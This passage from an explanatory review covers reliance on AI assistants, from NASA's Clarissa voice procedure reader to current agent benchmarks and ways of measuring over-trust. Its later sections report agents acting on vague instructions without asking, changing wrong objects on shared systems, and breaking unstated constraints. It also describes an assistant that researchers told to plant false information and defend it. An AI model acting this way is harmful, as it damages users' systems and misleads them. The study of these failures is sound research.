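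The version on the station covered five procedures, three for water testing and two for space suits. It had about 75 commands and a vocabulary of about 260 words, according to a NASA press release (2005). Its speech recogniser used a grammar that allowed only certain sentences. Rayner, Hockey and colleagues (2005) give two reasons for this choice in *A Voice Enabled Procedure Browser for the International Space Station*. They had no recordings with which to train a statistical recogniser, and the users were experts who had time to learn the commands and were comfortable with controlled language because they were former military pilots. They considered neither reason very strong, so they also built a statistical version for comparison.

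*Clarissa Spoken Dialogue System for Procedure Reading and Navigation*, by Hieronymus and Dowding, describes a system that guided astronauts through procedures by voice. Its designers worked out much of the meaning of the dialogue before astronauts used it. Because written procedures are hard to follow by ear, the designers turned some instructions into questions. For example, one written step sent the astronaut to a leak repair if a suit's pressure difference passed a limit. Clarissa asked whether it had passed the limit and, if the astronaut said yes, directed them to the repair. The people who wrote the procedures had to check that each spoken version matched the original. Astronauts could also ask which commands were available at that point, so they did not have to guess what the system could do.

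When a procedure called for a measurement, Clarissa asked for the value, confirmed it with the astronaut, and warned if it was out of range. The two checks complement each other. If the recogniser transcribes "fifty" as "fifteen" and both values are in range, the range check will miss the error, but an attentive person will catch it when the system reads the number back. Repeating the exact words is enough to catch this kind of error, as it is in aviation.

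An optional "challenge verify" mode required the astronaut to say that a critical step was complete before continuing. This made it harder to skip a step by accident, but it couldn't show that the astronaut had done the work. An astronaut could presumably say "done" as inattentively as Bainbridge's operators filled in their logs.

Clarissa also let users undo a misheard command. The software stored the whole state of the dialogue, including the user's place in the procedure, as a single object with a pointer to the previous state. To undo a command, it restored the previous state. In *A procedure assistant for astronauts in a functional programming architecture*, Aist, Rayner and colleagues describe how an earlier prototype handled corrections. For every output, the prototype also worked out the action that would reverse it. If the user said "I meant go to step two", the prototype returned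 to the earlier state, ran the reversing actions, and then carried out the intended command.

This design makes mistakes easy to correct as long as they affect only the software. If Clarissa jumps to the wrong step and the astronaut drains a water bag before the mistake is corrected, restoring the dialogue state does not refill the bag. The same limit applies to current agents when their actions affect a machine or another person, even if they can undo changes to files.

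### Deciding whether to act on what it heard

Clarissa's microphone stayed open so that astronauts could keep their hands free, so the system also picked up their conversations with each other and with mission control. The original version tried to process all of it. Later versions used context to help discard speech that seemed to be meant for someone else. For example, a "yes" could be an answer only if Clarissa had just asked a yes-or-no question. When Hieronymus and Dowding's team played recorded conversation to the system, it rejected 96% of the remarks and treated the other 4% as commands. Astronauts could use a "suspend" command to stop the system listening during a long conversation.

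Rayner and colleagues evaluated the two versions on 8,158 recorded utterances. The grammar-based version found no interpretation for 1.0% of them and a wrong one for 5.0%, for a total error of 6.0%. The statistical version did worse, at 2.8% and 7.4%, or 10.2% in total. With perfect transcripts, the grammar-based version's error fell to 1.6%, so most of its mistakes came from speech recognition. In both versions, wrong interpretations outnumbered missing ones. A small vocabulary therefore didn't guarantee that errors would be obvious, and the system needed a way to judge whether its own interpretation was good enough to act on.

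A second test measured that judgement on 10,409 utterances. The simplest method accepted an utterance if the recogniser's average confidence in the words was above a threshold. A better method used a trained classifier that also took into account which words the recogniser had identified. In the table below, the first three columns of figures are error rates, and the last combines the errors, weighted by seriousness.

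| Recogniser and method | Correctly read commands rejected | Misread commands accepted | Speech not meant for Clarissa accepted | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, confidence threshold | 7.1% | 48.7% | 8.9% | 7.0% |
| Grammar, trained classifier | 4.3% | 28.1% | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Statistical, trained classifier | 2.6% | 23.6% | 8.5% | 6.9% |

Adding the classifier improved the grammar-based version on every measure, but that version still acted on more than a quarter of the commands it misread. If it misread about 5% of commands, as in the first test, it would carry out a wrong command roughly once in every 70 commands. The two versions with classifiers had the same average error in deciding what to accept, 5.5%, but that single figure hides the fact that the statistical version let through nearly twice as much unrelated speech.

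To calculate the weighted loss, Rayner and colleagues gave a weight of 1 to rejecting a correctly read command, 2 to acting on a misread command, and 3 to acting on speech that was not addressed to Clarissa. They reasoned that a wrong action is considerably harder to correct than a wrong rejection, and that acting on someone else's conversation is worse still. They assigned no loss to rejecting an utterance that the system had misread or that was not meant for it.

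These weights determine how low the risk of error must be before Clarissa acts. Suppose the astronaut is certainly speaking to it, and let *p* be the probability that it has misread the command. Acting has an expected loss of 2*p*, and rejecting has an expected loss of 1 − *p* because it does harm only if the reading was right. Clarissa should therefore act only if 2*p* < 1 − *p*, or *p* < 1/3.

Now suppose the words are clear and the only doubt is whether the astronaut was talking to someone else. Acting on speech meant for another person has a weight of 3, so the condition becomes 3*p* < 1 − *p*, and *p* must be below one quarter. For any weight *w* on a wrong action, *p* must be below 1/(1 + *w*).

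Both doubts are often present. If *m* is the chance of a misread command and *s* the chance that the speech was for someone else, Clarissa should act only if 2*m* + 3*s* < 1 − *m* − *s*, or 3*m* + 4*s* < 1. With a 15% chance of each, the left side is 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05, so it should reject the utterance. A system that compared only the total chance of error, 30%, with one third would wrongly accept it.

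A limit of one third is reasonable for a procedure reader because if Clarissa reads out the wrong step, the astronaut will usually hear the mistake and can say "undo". The limit falls to 1% for an action that does 99 times as much harm when wrong as a needless rejection. The general rule for asking is similarly strict about deleting shared branches. However, Clarissa's designers chose its weights by intuition rather than from measured harm. They also used the same weights for every command, even though losing a voice note may matter more than hearing the wrong step.

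The weights may also understate the harm of rejection. Clarissa treated rejected speech as meant for someone else, so an astronaut whose command it had rejected would have to notice that nothing had happened and work out why. Suchman's photocopier users struggled with similar ambiguity when the machine did not respond as they expected.

There is much less evidence from actual use than from recordings. Hieronymus and Dowding report that 37 people worked through two procedures in an auditorium filled with recorded station noise, and that the system remained usable. About 16 astronauts took part in trials. The word error rate for Russian-accented speakers was perhaps double that for native speakers and led to many corrections. Astronaut John Phillips installed the software on the station on 27 June 2005, completed a training session, and then deactivated it, according to that day's status report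 from NASA (2005). Stephens (2005) called the test successful in *Space-station astronauts test voice-operated computer system developed under UC contract with NASA*.

These tests measured whether Clarissa recognised commands, so they provide little evidence about over-trust. They don't show whether astronauts stopped looking at the written procedure or would have noticed if the system had skipped a step.

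### What everyday users expected from voice assistants

Astronauts could learn Clarissa's commands in training, while people with Siri, Google Now or Cortana on their phones mostly had to discover what the assistant could do. Luger and Sellen (2016), in *"Like Having a Really Bad PA"*, interviewed 14 people who already used such assistants and found a wide gap between what they expected and what they got. The interviewees had trouble telling what the assistant was capable of and whether it was learning from them. Jokes and playful replies drew some people in, but also suggested more intelligence than the assistant had.

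People adapted by cutting requests down to keywords and pronouncing them carefully. Foreign speakers using Clarissa had similarly found expressions that the system recognised and stuck to them. Many of Luger and Sellen's interviewees also limited the assistant to simple jobs, such as setting a reminder or checking the weather, and hesitated to let it make calls or send messages. Their trust had become specific to each function, as Lee and See recommend, but only after disappointing experiences. Some may also have given up on functions that worked.

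The study relies on the memories of a small group who had kept using their assistants, so it can't measure reliance or represent those who had stopped. It does suggest that people learn to be cautious when an assistant fails often and obviously. Users of a current assistant that usually produces plausible results have far fewer chances to learn this caution, even if some of the results are wrong.

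### Earlier systems and current assistants

Language models removed much of the effort of finding words that the machine would accept. But because they can interpret almost any sentence, they rarely report that they failed to understand, so users lose that check. *AI Assistants for Spaceflight Procedures* (Bensch, Bensch and colleagues, 2024) describes CORE, a prototype for astronauts that shows the difference in a task very close to Clarissa's. CORE connects GPT-4 to ten public space-station procedures. Astronauts can phrase questions freely, and CORE looks up the relevant procedure before it answers.

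CORE's designers tried to restore some of the old limits. They instructed the model in writing to repeat each step word for word and to point out missing information. In first tests, CORE quoted a requested resuscitation step correctly and declined unrelated questions. But Clarissa's limits were built into its grammar and prepared text, while CORE's depend on the model following instructions, so it could still shorten a step or fill a gap with something plausible. Bensch and colleagues had not yet run a user study, so their results do not show how often this happens or whether an astronaut would notice.

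The table below compares the systems' designs but can't be used to rank them by safety. Clarissa's users were trained astronauts, while the people Suchman studied had never used the photocopier before. LUNAR's 78% is the share of suitable questions it answered, Clarissa's 6.0% is the share of recorded utterances it misinterpreted or did not interpret, and the accounts of ELIZA contain no error rate. In none of these studies did the same people do the same task with both an old system and a new one. A narrow system might also just move the risk elsewhere if people use a less reliable method for the work it doesn't cover.

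| System | Coverage | Visible limits | Refusal | Confirmation | Undo | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | Any typed sentence, with no understanding | Hidden by the therapist role | None; gives an empty remark | None | Nothing to undo | User credits it with understanding |
| LUNAR | Questions about moon-rock data | Names unknown words | Reports that it cannot parse the question | None described | Little need, as most requests only read data | No answer, or an answer to the literal question |
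| Photocopier help system | A fixed set of copying jobs | Shows the jobs, but not how little it detects | Does not move on until it registers the expected event | Next instruction seems to confirm the last step | User restarts the job | Both sides continue after an undetected mistake |
| Clarissa | Five procedures, about 75 commands | Lists available commands on request | Discards unclear or unrelated speech | Confirms values; can require a report of each step | Restores the previous dialogue state | Mishears a command, or ignores a good one |
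| Voice assistants in 2016 | Everyday phone tasks | Users learn them by trial and error | Often fails to understand, or offers a web search | Varies by task | Varies by task | User expects too much, then keeps to simple tasks |
| Current assistants and agents | Almost any request | Few visible in the text box | Possible, but depends on the model and its instructions | Clarifying questions and permission prompts, used unevenly | Good for versioned files; often impossible for outside effects | Plausible answer or action based on a wrong reading |

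## How trust and reliance are measured

The tests of Clarissa counted the system's mistakes but did not record whether astronauts noticed them. Research on over-trust also has to measure people, usually by asking them about their trust and observing how much they rely on the system. Both trust and reliance are hard to measure, and the same decisions can seem careful or careless depending on the formula used to score reliance.

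### Questionnaires

Many researchers measure trust with a 12-item scale for automated systems that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate a matching set of items from 1 to 7. Five items express suspicion, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Six express confidence, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". The last item, "I am familiar with the system", is a doubtful sign of trust, since an operator may distrust a machine because they know it well.

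The scale covers both honesty and competence. If a researcher reverses the suspicious items and averages all 12, a user who thinks an assistant is honest but often wrong can get the same score as one who thinks it is accurate but doubts the vendor's motives. Newer scales separate some of these judgements. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes two such scales. The Trust of Automated Systems Test gives separate scores for how well people think they understand a system and how well they think it performs. Someone whose database assistant has always returned plausible figures might rate its performance highly but not know where it gets them. The Trust in AI Scale, written for AI, has several dimensions, including ability, integrity, transparency and vigilance, under a general trust factor.

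A high score on any of these scales does not show that trust is well calibrated, because the scales do not measure the assistant's reliability. Suppose two maintenance teams both rate their assistants 6 out of 7, but one assistant is right 99% of the time and the other 70%. The second team may well trust its assistant too much, but the scores alone would not show it. A single score also averages over everything the assistant does, so it can hide excessive trust in one function.

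Ventura and colleagues asked a representative sample of 418 people in the UK to judge 15 predictions by an AI system that classified images of skin lesions, then compared each person's ratings with the system's performance on the cases that person saw. Participants found it hard to distinguish their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or its likely accuracy, so the fine distinctions in a questionnaire may mean little to the people who fill it in. The set of cases each person saw also explained substantially more of the variation in ratings than what the researchers had told participants about the system beforehand. Two studies of the same assistant could therefore report different levels of trust just because they used different examples. This method also needs a rule for converting ratings into percentages, and it is not obvious what accuracy a rating of 4 out of 5 represents.

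### Measuring what people do

The simplest measure of reliance is the acceptance rate, the share of an assistant's recommendations that the person accepts. It includes cases in which the person would have done the same thing anyway. To exclude these cases, researchers ask the person for an answer before the advice and another after it. They then calculate the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the assistant's answer.

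Neither measure requires the researcher to know the correct answer, so both can be used when it is unknown. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended, talked to an assistant that argued the budget was too high, and decided again. The researchers counted a switch to rejection as following the assistant, whether or not the budget was too high. A switch fraction therefore measures influence, which may improve or worsen the decision.

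For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| / |advice − initial estimate|

Suppose a technician estimates that a tank will take 60 minutes to drain, the assistant's estimate is 80, and the technician settles on 75. The weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the technician ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The formula ignores the direction of the change, so a technician who moved from 60 to 45, away from the advice, would also score 0.75. The weight is undefined when the first estimate and the advice are the same. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) prints the fraction upside down in an appendix, which would give 1.33 in this example.

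Researchers can also record whether people check an assistant's output. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) counts the web pages participants visited before answering a question, and relates their fact-checking to whether the chatbot was right. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking clicks on sources and follow-up questions, and suggest that heavy reliance with little checking may be a warning sign even when the usual measures look fine. Checking time is easy to log but ambiguous, because an expert may need only two seconds to approve a familiar command, and a user who takes two minutes may have been on the phone. Follow-up questions are also ambiguous, since they may express doubt or just ask for the next step.

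### A worked example

Suppose an assistant recommends 100 commands, one at a time, and the user decides whether to run each. Eighty of the recommendations are right and 20 are wrong. The user accepts 76 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 91 of 100 accepted | 91% | Whether the nine rejected commands were the wrong ones |
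| Over-reliance | 15 of 20 wrong ones accepted | 75% | How rare wrong commands are, and how many right ones the user rejected to avoid them |
| Under-reliance | 4 of 80 right ones rejected | 5% | Whether the user was checking at all, since accepting everything would give 0% |
| d′ | 1.645 − 0.674 | 0.97 | How willing the user is to accept commands in general, and how much harm each kind of mistake does |

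The user made 81 right decisions by accepting 76 right commands and rejecting five wrong ones. Accepting every command would have produced 80, so the user's checking added one right decision. None of the first three percentages shows this. Anthropic's 93% acceptance rate for permission prompts similarly doesn't show how many bad commands users caught.

The index d′ ("d-prime") comes from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say yes. To calculate it, a researcher converts the acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations into positions on a standard normal curve and subtracts the second from the first. Here, the 95% rate for right recommendations corresponds to 1.645 standard deviations above the mean and the 75% rate for wrong ones to 0.674, so d′ is 0.97. A d′ of 0 means the user accepted right and wrong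 recommendations at the same rate.

A more cautious user could have almost the same d′ but accept only 55 of the 80 right commands and six of the 20 wrong ones, for a d′ of 1.01. This user runs nine fewer wrong commands than the first but rejects 21 more right ones. If running a wrong command does more than about 2.3 times (21/9) as much harm as rejecting a right one, the cautious user causes less harm overall, despite making only 69 correct decisions out of 100. The ratio is probably much higher for deletions on a shared server.

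With only 20 wrong recommendations, these figures are also imprecise. If the first user had accepted one more of them, over-reliance would have risen to 80% and d′ would have fallen to 0.80. The problem is worse with more accurate assistants, because the researcher has to collect many more decisions to observe enough errors.

### Comparing answers before and after advice

The 15 wrong commands in the example may include some that the user would have run without any advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, consider it ethically important whether an AI system's advice led a person into a mistake or matched one the person had already made. They therefore have participants decide, receive the advice, and decide again, a method that comes from research on how people take advice from each other.

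They then set aside every case in which the first answer matched the advice, since nobody can tell from the outcome whether such a person relied on the AI or on themselves. Suppose the user in the example had first noted which commands they would run, and had agreed with the assistant on 60 of its right recommendations and 10 of its wrong ones. That leaves 30 disagreements:

| User's first answer | Assistant's recommendation | User followed the assistant | User kept the first answer |
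|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 16 (correct AI reliance) | 4 (incorrect self-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | 5 (incorrect AI reliance) | 5 (correct self-reliance) |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the first row in which the user followed the assistant, 16/20 or 80%. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the second row in which the user kept their own answer, 5/10 or 50%. The assistant misled the user in five of the 15 cases of over-reliance. In the other ten, the user had already made the same mistake.

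Schemmer and colleagues report the two ratios separately because a design change can improve one and damage the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. A combined score can also rise because people follow advice slightly more often, which improves the total when most of the advice is right. This seems to have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

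The method works only if people have their own answer before they see the advice. Someone who asks an agent to write a migration script has usually not written one first, and requiring one would remove the reason for using the agent. Asking for a first answer may also change the behaviour under study, because people who commit to a judgement first tend to over-rely less.

### Separating poor reliance from poor judgement

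A person can accept too many wrong recommendations because they are too willing to accept in general, or because they cannot tell which ones are wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to calculate how much each problem contributes. The paper responds to a contradiction in the literature. People working with AI often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they rely on it too little. But when researchers apply the usual count, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests people rely on it too much.

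Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. In the example, this is 21 of 30 disagreements, or 70%. They then compare four scores, which here are numbers of right decisions:

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the assistant or always keeping one's own answer. The assistant is right 80 times and the user alone 70 times, so the baseline is 80.
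- The benchmark is the score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the same information and both answers. If that information is enough to settle every disagreement, the benchmark is 60 + 30 = 90.
- The constrained benchmark is the best possible score for someone who follows the assistant exactly as often as the user did. Following it 21 times means accepting all 20 right recommendations and one wrong one, which gives 89.
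- The user's actual score is 81.

Combining the two sources could gain at most 90 − 80 = 10 correct decisions. Reliance loss is the gap between the two benchmarks as a share of that gain, (90 − 89)/10 or 10%. Discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the actual score as a share of the same gain, (89 − 81)/10 or 80%. Persuading this user to accept slightly fewer commands would therefore gain at most one correct decision, while helping them see which commands are wrong could gain eight. The 75% over-reliance figure does not show this difference.

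The result depends on what the user could have known. Suppose that, from the commands and logs on the screen, the user could detect only five of the ten mistakes they had initially avoided, and the other five look exactly like good recommendations. A rational decision-maker would then follow the assistant in 25 of the 30 disagreements, or 83%. By this definition, the user, at 70%, under-relies on the assistant, even though they accepted 15 of its 20 wrong recommendations. Schemmer and colleagues make a related point that when errors follow no detectable pattern, the best policy is to follow whichever party is right more often.

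Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments and found sources of loss in each that the original interpretation had missed. Experimenters can estimate the benchmark because they chose the cases and know the answers, but a company looking at its own approval logs would generally have to guess how many of its agents' mistakes a careful reader could have spotted.

### Which measures researchers use

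Raees and Papangelis reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice, meaning that people follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Their searches for work from 2018 to 2025 returned 729 results, and 22 studies met their criteria. Sixteen of these reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance.

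The studies also define the terms differently. Ten followed what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final decision, and ten followed Schemmer and colleagues. The other two took a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the person helped or harmed. If someone starts with a wrong answer, receives correct advice and adopts it, this would count as appropriate reliance under the first view, correct AI reliance under the second, and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third.

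Measures with the same name can use different formulas. The review's appendix defines over-reliance as the number of right answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by all initial disagreements. In the worked example, this gives 5/30, or 17%, compared with 75% from the earlier calculation. The corresponding formula for under-reliance gives 13% instead of 5%. Readers can't compare over-reliance percentages from two papers without checking the denominator in each.

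The evidence also comes from settings that differ from operational work. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mainly crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Most asked people to accept or reject one answer to a question with a known solution. Raees and Papangelis conclude that generative AI may need different measures, and that researchers have rarely followed how reliance changes over repeated use.

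### Signs of over-reliance during a conversation

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of over-reliance that a system could detect while a person is still working. Their 77 participants, recruited from two universities, ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each attempt. They worked with a GPT-4 assistant that the researchers had instructed to give plausible false information and to defend it if challenged. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses.

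For the article and the trip, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors (11 and 20 respectively) that survived into the final answer. For the ranking task, it was based on how much worse people did with the assistant than without it. The researchers cut the logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used a neural network to compress each window into a short list of numbers, and grouped similar windows into clusters. Five patterns emerged:

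- In trip planning, people with high over-reliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low over-reliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
- People with low over-reliance often read the task carefully before they consulted the assistant. This pattern never appeared in a high over-reliance cluster.
- When ranking equipment, people with high over-reliance went back to the assistant for each item, while others read its answer once and then worked alone.
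- When summarising, people with high over-reliance scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text. Others made small edits at precise points.
- Some people with high over-reliance paused, questioned an answer they doubted, and then accepted it. One participant explained that they had discussed their disagreement with the assistant and "it convinced me".

The last pattern, though seen in only nine participants, is a good reason not to count follow-up questions as checks. The assistant that made the mistake may answer such a question by justifying the mistake again.

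The study reports correlations and does not show that they can predict who will over-rely. Liu and colleagues say they had too little data to build a predictive model, and they give no accuracy figure for identifying over-reliant people. They tested whether each cluster's average over-reliance score was similar in the data used to form the clusters and in held-back data. Of 154 clusters, 54 passed, with averages within 0.15 of each other and no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores. Only 18 of the 54 were associated with clearly high or low over-reliance. A small cluster can pass the significance test because it has too few members for the test to detect a difference.

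Each window had the participant's score for the whole task, so the analysis cannot show when someone accepted an error. The scores could also make a person who wrote a very short itinerary in the trip-planning task look careful, because a short itinerary had less room for planted errors. The researchers had told participants to use the assistant and set a time limit that made it hard to finish without one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that frequent copying under those conditions may partly reflect haste.

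### Where the measures break down

How much people say they trust an AI only partly matches how much they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers to a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less trust, and one said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". However, *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that people who use chatbots check answers routinely, whatever they think of the system. If so, researchers who treat checking as a sign of distrust will underestimate how much careful people trust the system.

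Benk and Sokol criticise the field for measuring trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although they are different concepts. Researchers have used how many times a person follows AI predictions as evidence about both. In a typical experiment, they make the system more or less trustworthy and observe whether people rely on it accordingly. An operator who approves everything because of a deadline would then appear to trust the assistant too much, even if they expect it to fail.

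Long answers cause a different problem, because a person may accept some parts and reject others. For example, an assistant's summary of a production fault might identify the right pump, give the wrong time and recommend a sensible repair, and an engineer might correct the time but follow the recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the assistant's text survives into the final version, for instance by counting edits. This captures adoption in finer detail, but copying a correct paragraph scores the same as copying a wrong one. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) instead codes each conversation for whether ChatGPT's answer was correct and relevant, whether the student adopted it, and whether the student's final answer was right, though this still requires questions with right answers.

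Where there is no right answer, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcome, so that over-reliance means relying on the assistant and failing to reach one's goal. But luck affects outcomes, so someone who sensibly followed good advice would count as over-relying if an unrelated fault spoiled the job. *Offloading Score* (2026) uses a different outcome, how well people could recall a system after working on it with AI. People who had handed over more of the work generally recalled less, and the researchers set their threshold for over-reliance at the point where recall became undesirably low. But a few participants relied heavily on the AI and still remembered the system well, including one who had used it to plan in a back-and-forth discussion. The same amount of reliance can evidently harm some people and not others.

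Researchers may have no correct answer against which to judge an agent's action. Benk and Sokol object that the framework of Guo and colleagues works only when the decision problem is already settled. A vague request such as "clean up old branches" leaves it unsettled. A researcher could ask the user afterwards which branches they meant, but seeing the result may have changed the user's memory of what they wanted. Counting how often people reverse an agent's actions captures only the mistakes they noticed. Planting wrong actions in a test system provides a correct answer, but only because the researcher has decided in advance what the instruction means.

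## Tests of the assistants: ambiguity, long conversations and self-reports

Most tests of how assistants handle ambiguity remove part of a complete instruction and score the assistant against the original, which supplies the correct answer. They usually have no human participants, so they measure how often the assistant misunderstands an instruction but not whether a person would have caught the mistake.

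### Early evidence that models skipped the checking

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared GPT-3.5 with people on the grounding steps that Clark and Brennan described. They took written conversations in which one party was a language teacher, an emotional supporter or someone asking for donations. At each of that person's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message instead. They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements, and found that GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain one of these. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, while GPT-3.5 did so in 0.6% of its messages in those conversations and never in the other two sets.

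Training seems to be part of the cause. Developers commonly train a model to produce the responses that raters prefer. When Shaikh and colleagues did this with a small open model, its use of these steps became less like people's as training went on. In the data they used, 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more follow-up questions in emotional support conversations raised their share from 11% of messages to 42%, well above the human rate of 28%, but GPT-3.5 still often asked them at different points than the human supporters did. Frequent questions are therefore weak evidence that an assistant asks at the right times.

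### Whether agents ask when something is missing

Newer tests give an agent a task with incomplete or unclear instructions. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 software and database tasks that leading models could already do and introduced three to five problems into the instructions for each. Some were missing values, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick", and others were ambiguous or contradictory requirements. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who supplied a detail only when asked about it.

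Many of the gaps became apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. An assistant that asks no questions at the start may therefore have some later.

In April 2026, every model tested scored much lower when it had to ask for missing details. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the details, but only 39% when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%.

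The benchmark also scores the agent's questions. If P is the share of questions that address a real gap and R is the share of gaps the agent asks about, the score is 2PR/(P + R). An agent that found 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, would score 14.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 32% on the database tasks. It asked far too few questions, so although 54% of them addressed a real gap, they covered only 23% of the gaps.

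Models have improved greatly since then. On the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the scores are 9.7 for GPT-5.4, 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, 59.0 for Claude Opus 5.5, 65.3 for GPT-6 Astra, 77.3 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 79.7 for Muse Wonder 1.0. These figures appear to be the percentage of all tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Anyone still relying on the April results in November would have badly underestimated the best agents.

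A high score on HiL-Bench doesn't guarantee that an agent will ask questions in everyday use. Agents in the test are told that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask about anything they cannot work out. Commercial products may not encourage such questions. In *HiL-Dynamics* (May 2026), Trinh, Luu and colleagues ran several products on HiL-Bench tasks and found that some harnesses discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had started work. With default settings, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Instructions that insisted on asking raised Codex to 53%, but the best tuning raised Claude Code only to 15%, because it tended to infer answers from the existing code instead.

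Agents also differ in whether they hand over a task they cannot finish. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), some agents had a tool for passing a blocked task to a human. With the tool, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra made about two to four further tool calls after finding evidence of the block, compared with ten or eleven without it. The Qwen3-Coder models rarely used the tool.

### Which gaps lead to a question

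An assistant that follows the simple rule for asking weighs the probability of a misreading, *q*, against the loss from acting on it, *L*. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 routine software operations jobs, such as deleting old branches, and found that they responded somewhat to *q* and hardly at all to *L*. Each job had 32 versions of the instruction, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified its object, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. The agents ran without permission prompts.

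Of the runs in which an agent acted, 68% had exactly the effect the user intended when the instruction named a unique object. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", only 9% did, and 75% affected a wrong object. Agents asked more often as the object became less clear, possibly because they could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant. But the risk to other people barely changed how often they acted, which was in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones.

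In tests by Ji and colleagues, the share of runs that ended in a question ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%, depending on the model and harness. Codex-5.1-mini ended 31.8% of its runs with a question in OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% in another. The models tested were smaller or older than today's best, so these rates may well be out of date.

Some models can weigh harm well when given the numbers. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 324 scenarios that specify how reliable a partner is and how much would be lost by checking the partner's work or letting an error through. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of them. It scores only 32 on HiL-Bench. The two tests differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that this model finds it harder to notice a gap than to decide what to do about it.

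An agent may also have no sign that its instruction is missing something. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared gaps in the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) and the constraints (such as which files the agent must not open). They ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so they estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete instruction.

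| Instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, with questions answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
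| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the goal was missing, agents usually left the work unfinished, which a user is likely to notice. Without the constraints, they finished as often as with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. That result is partly a product of the test, because an agent can't be expected to obey a rule nobody stated. Still, users who forget to mention a prohibition can't count on the agent to ask about it.

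### Asking the right questions

An agent can ask many questions and still miss the facts that matter. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested this with 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. An operator knew facts that were absent from the agent's request and records, and optimisation software calculated how much each fact mattered:

regret = min over plans *x* of max(loss of *x* if the fact is false, loss of *x* if it is true)

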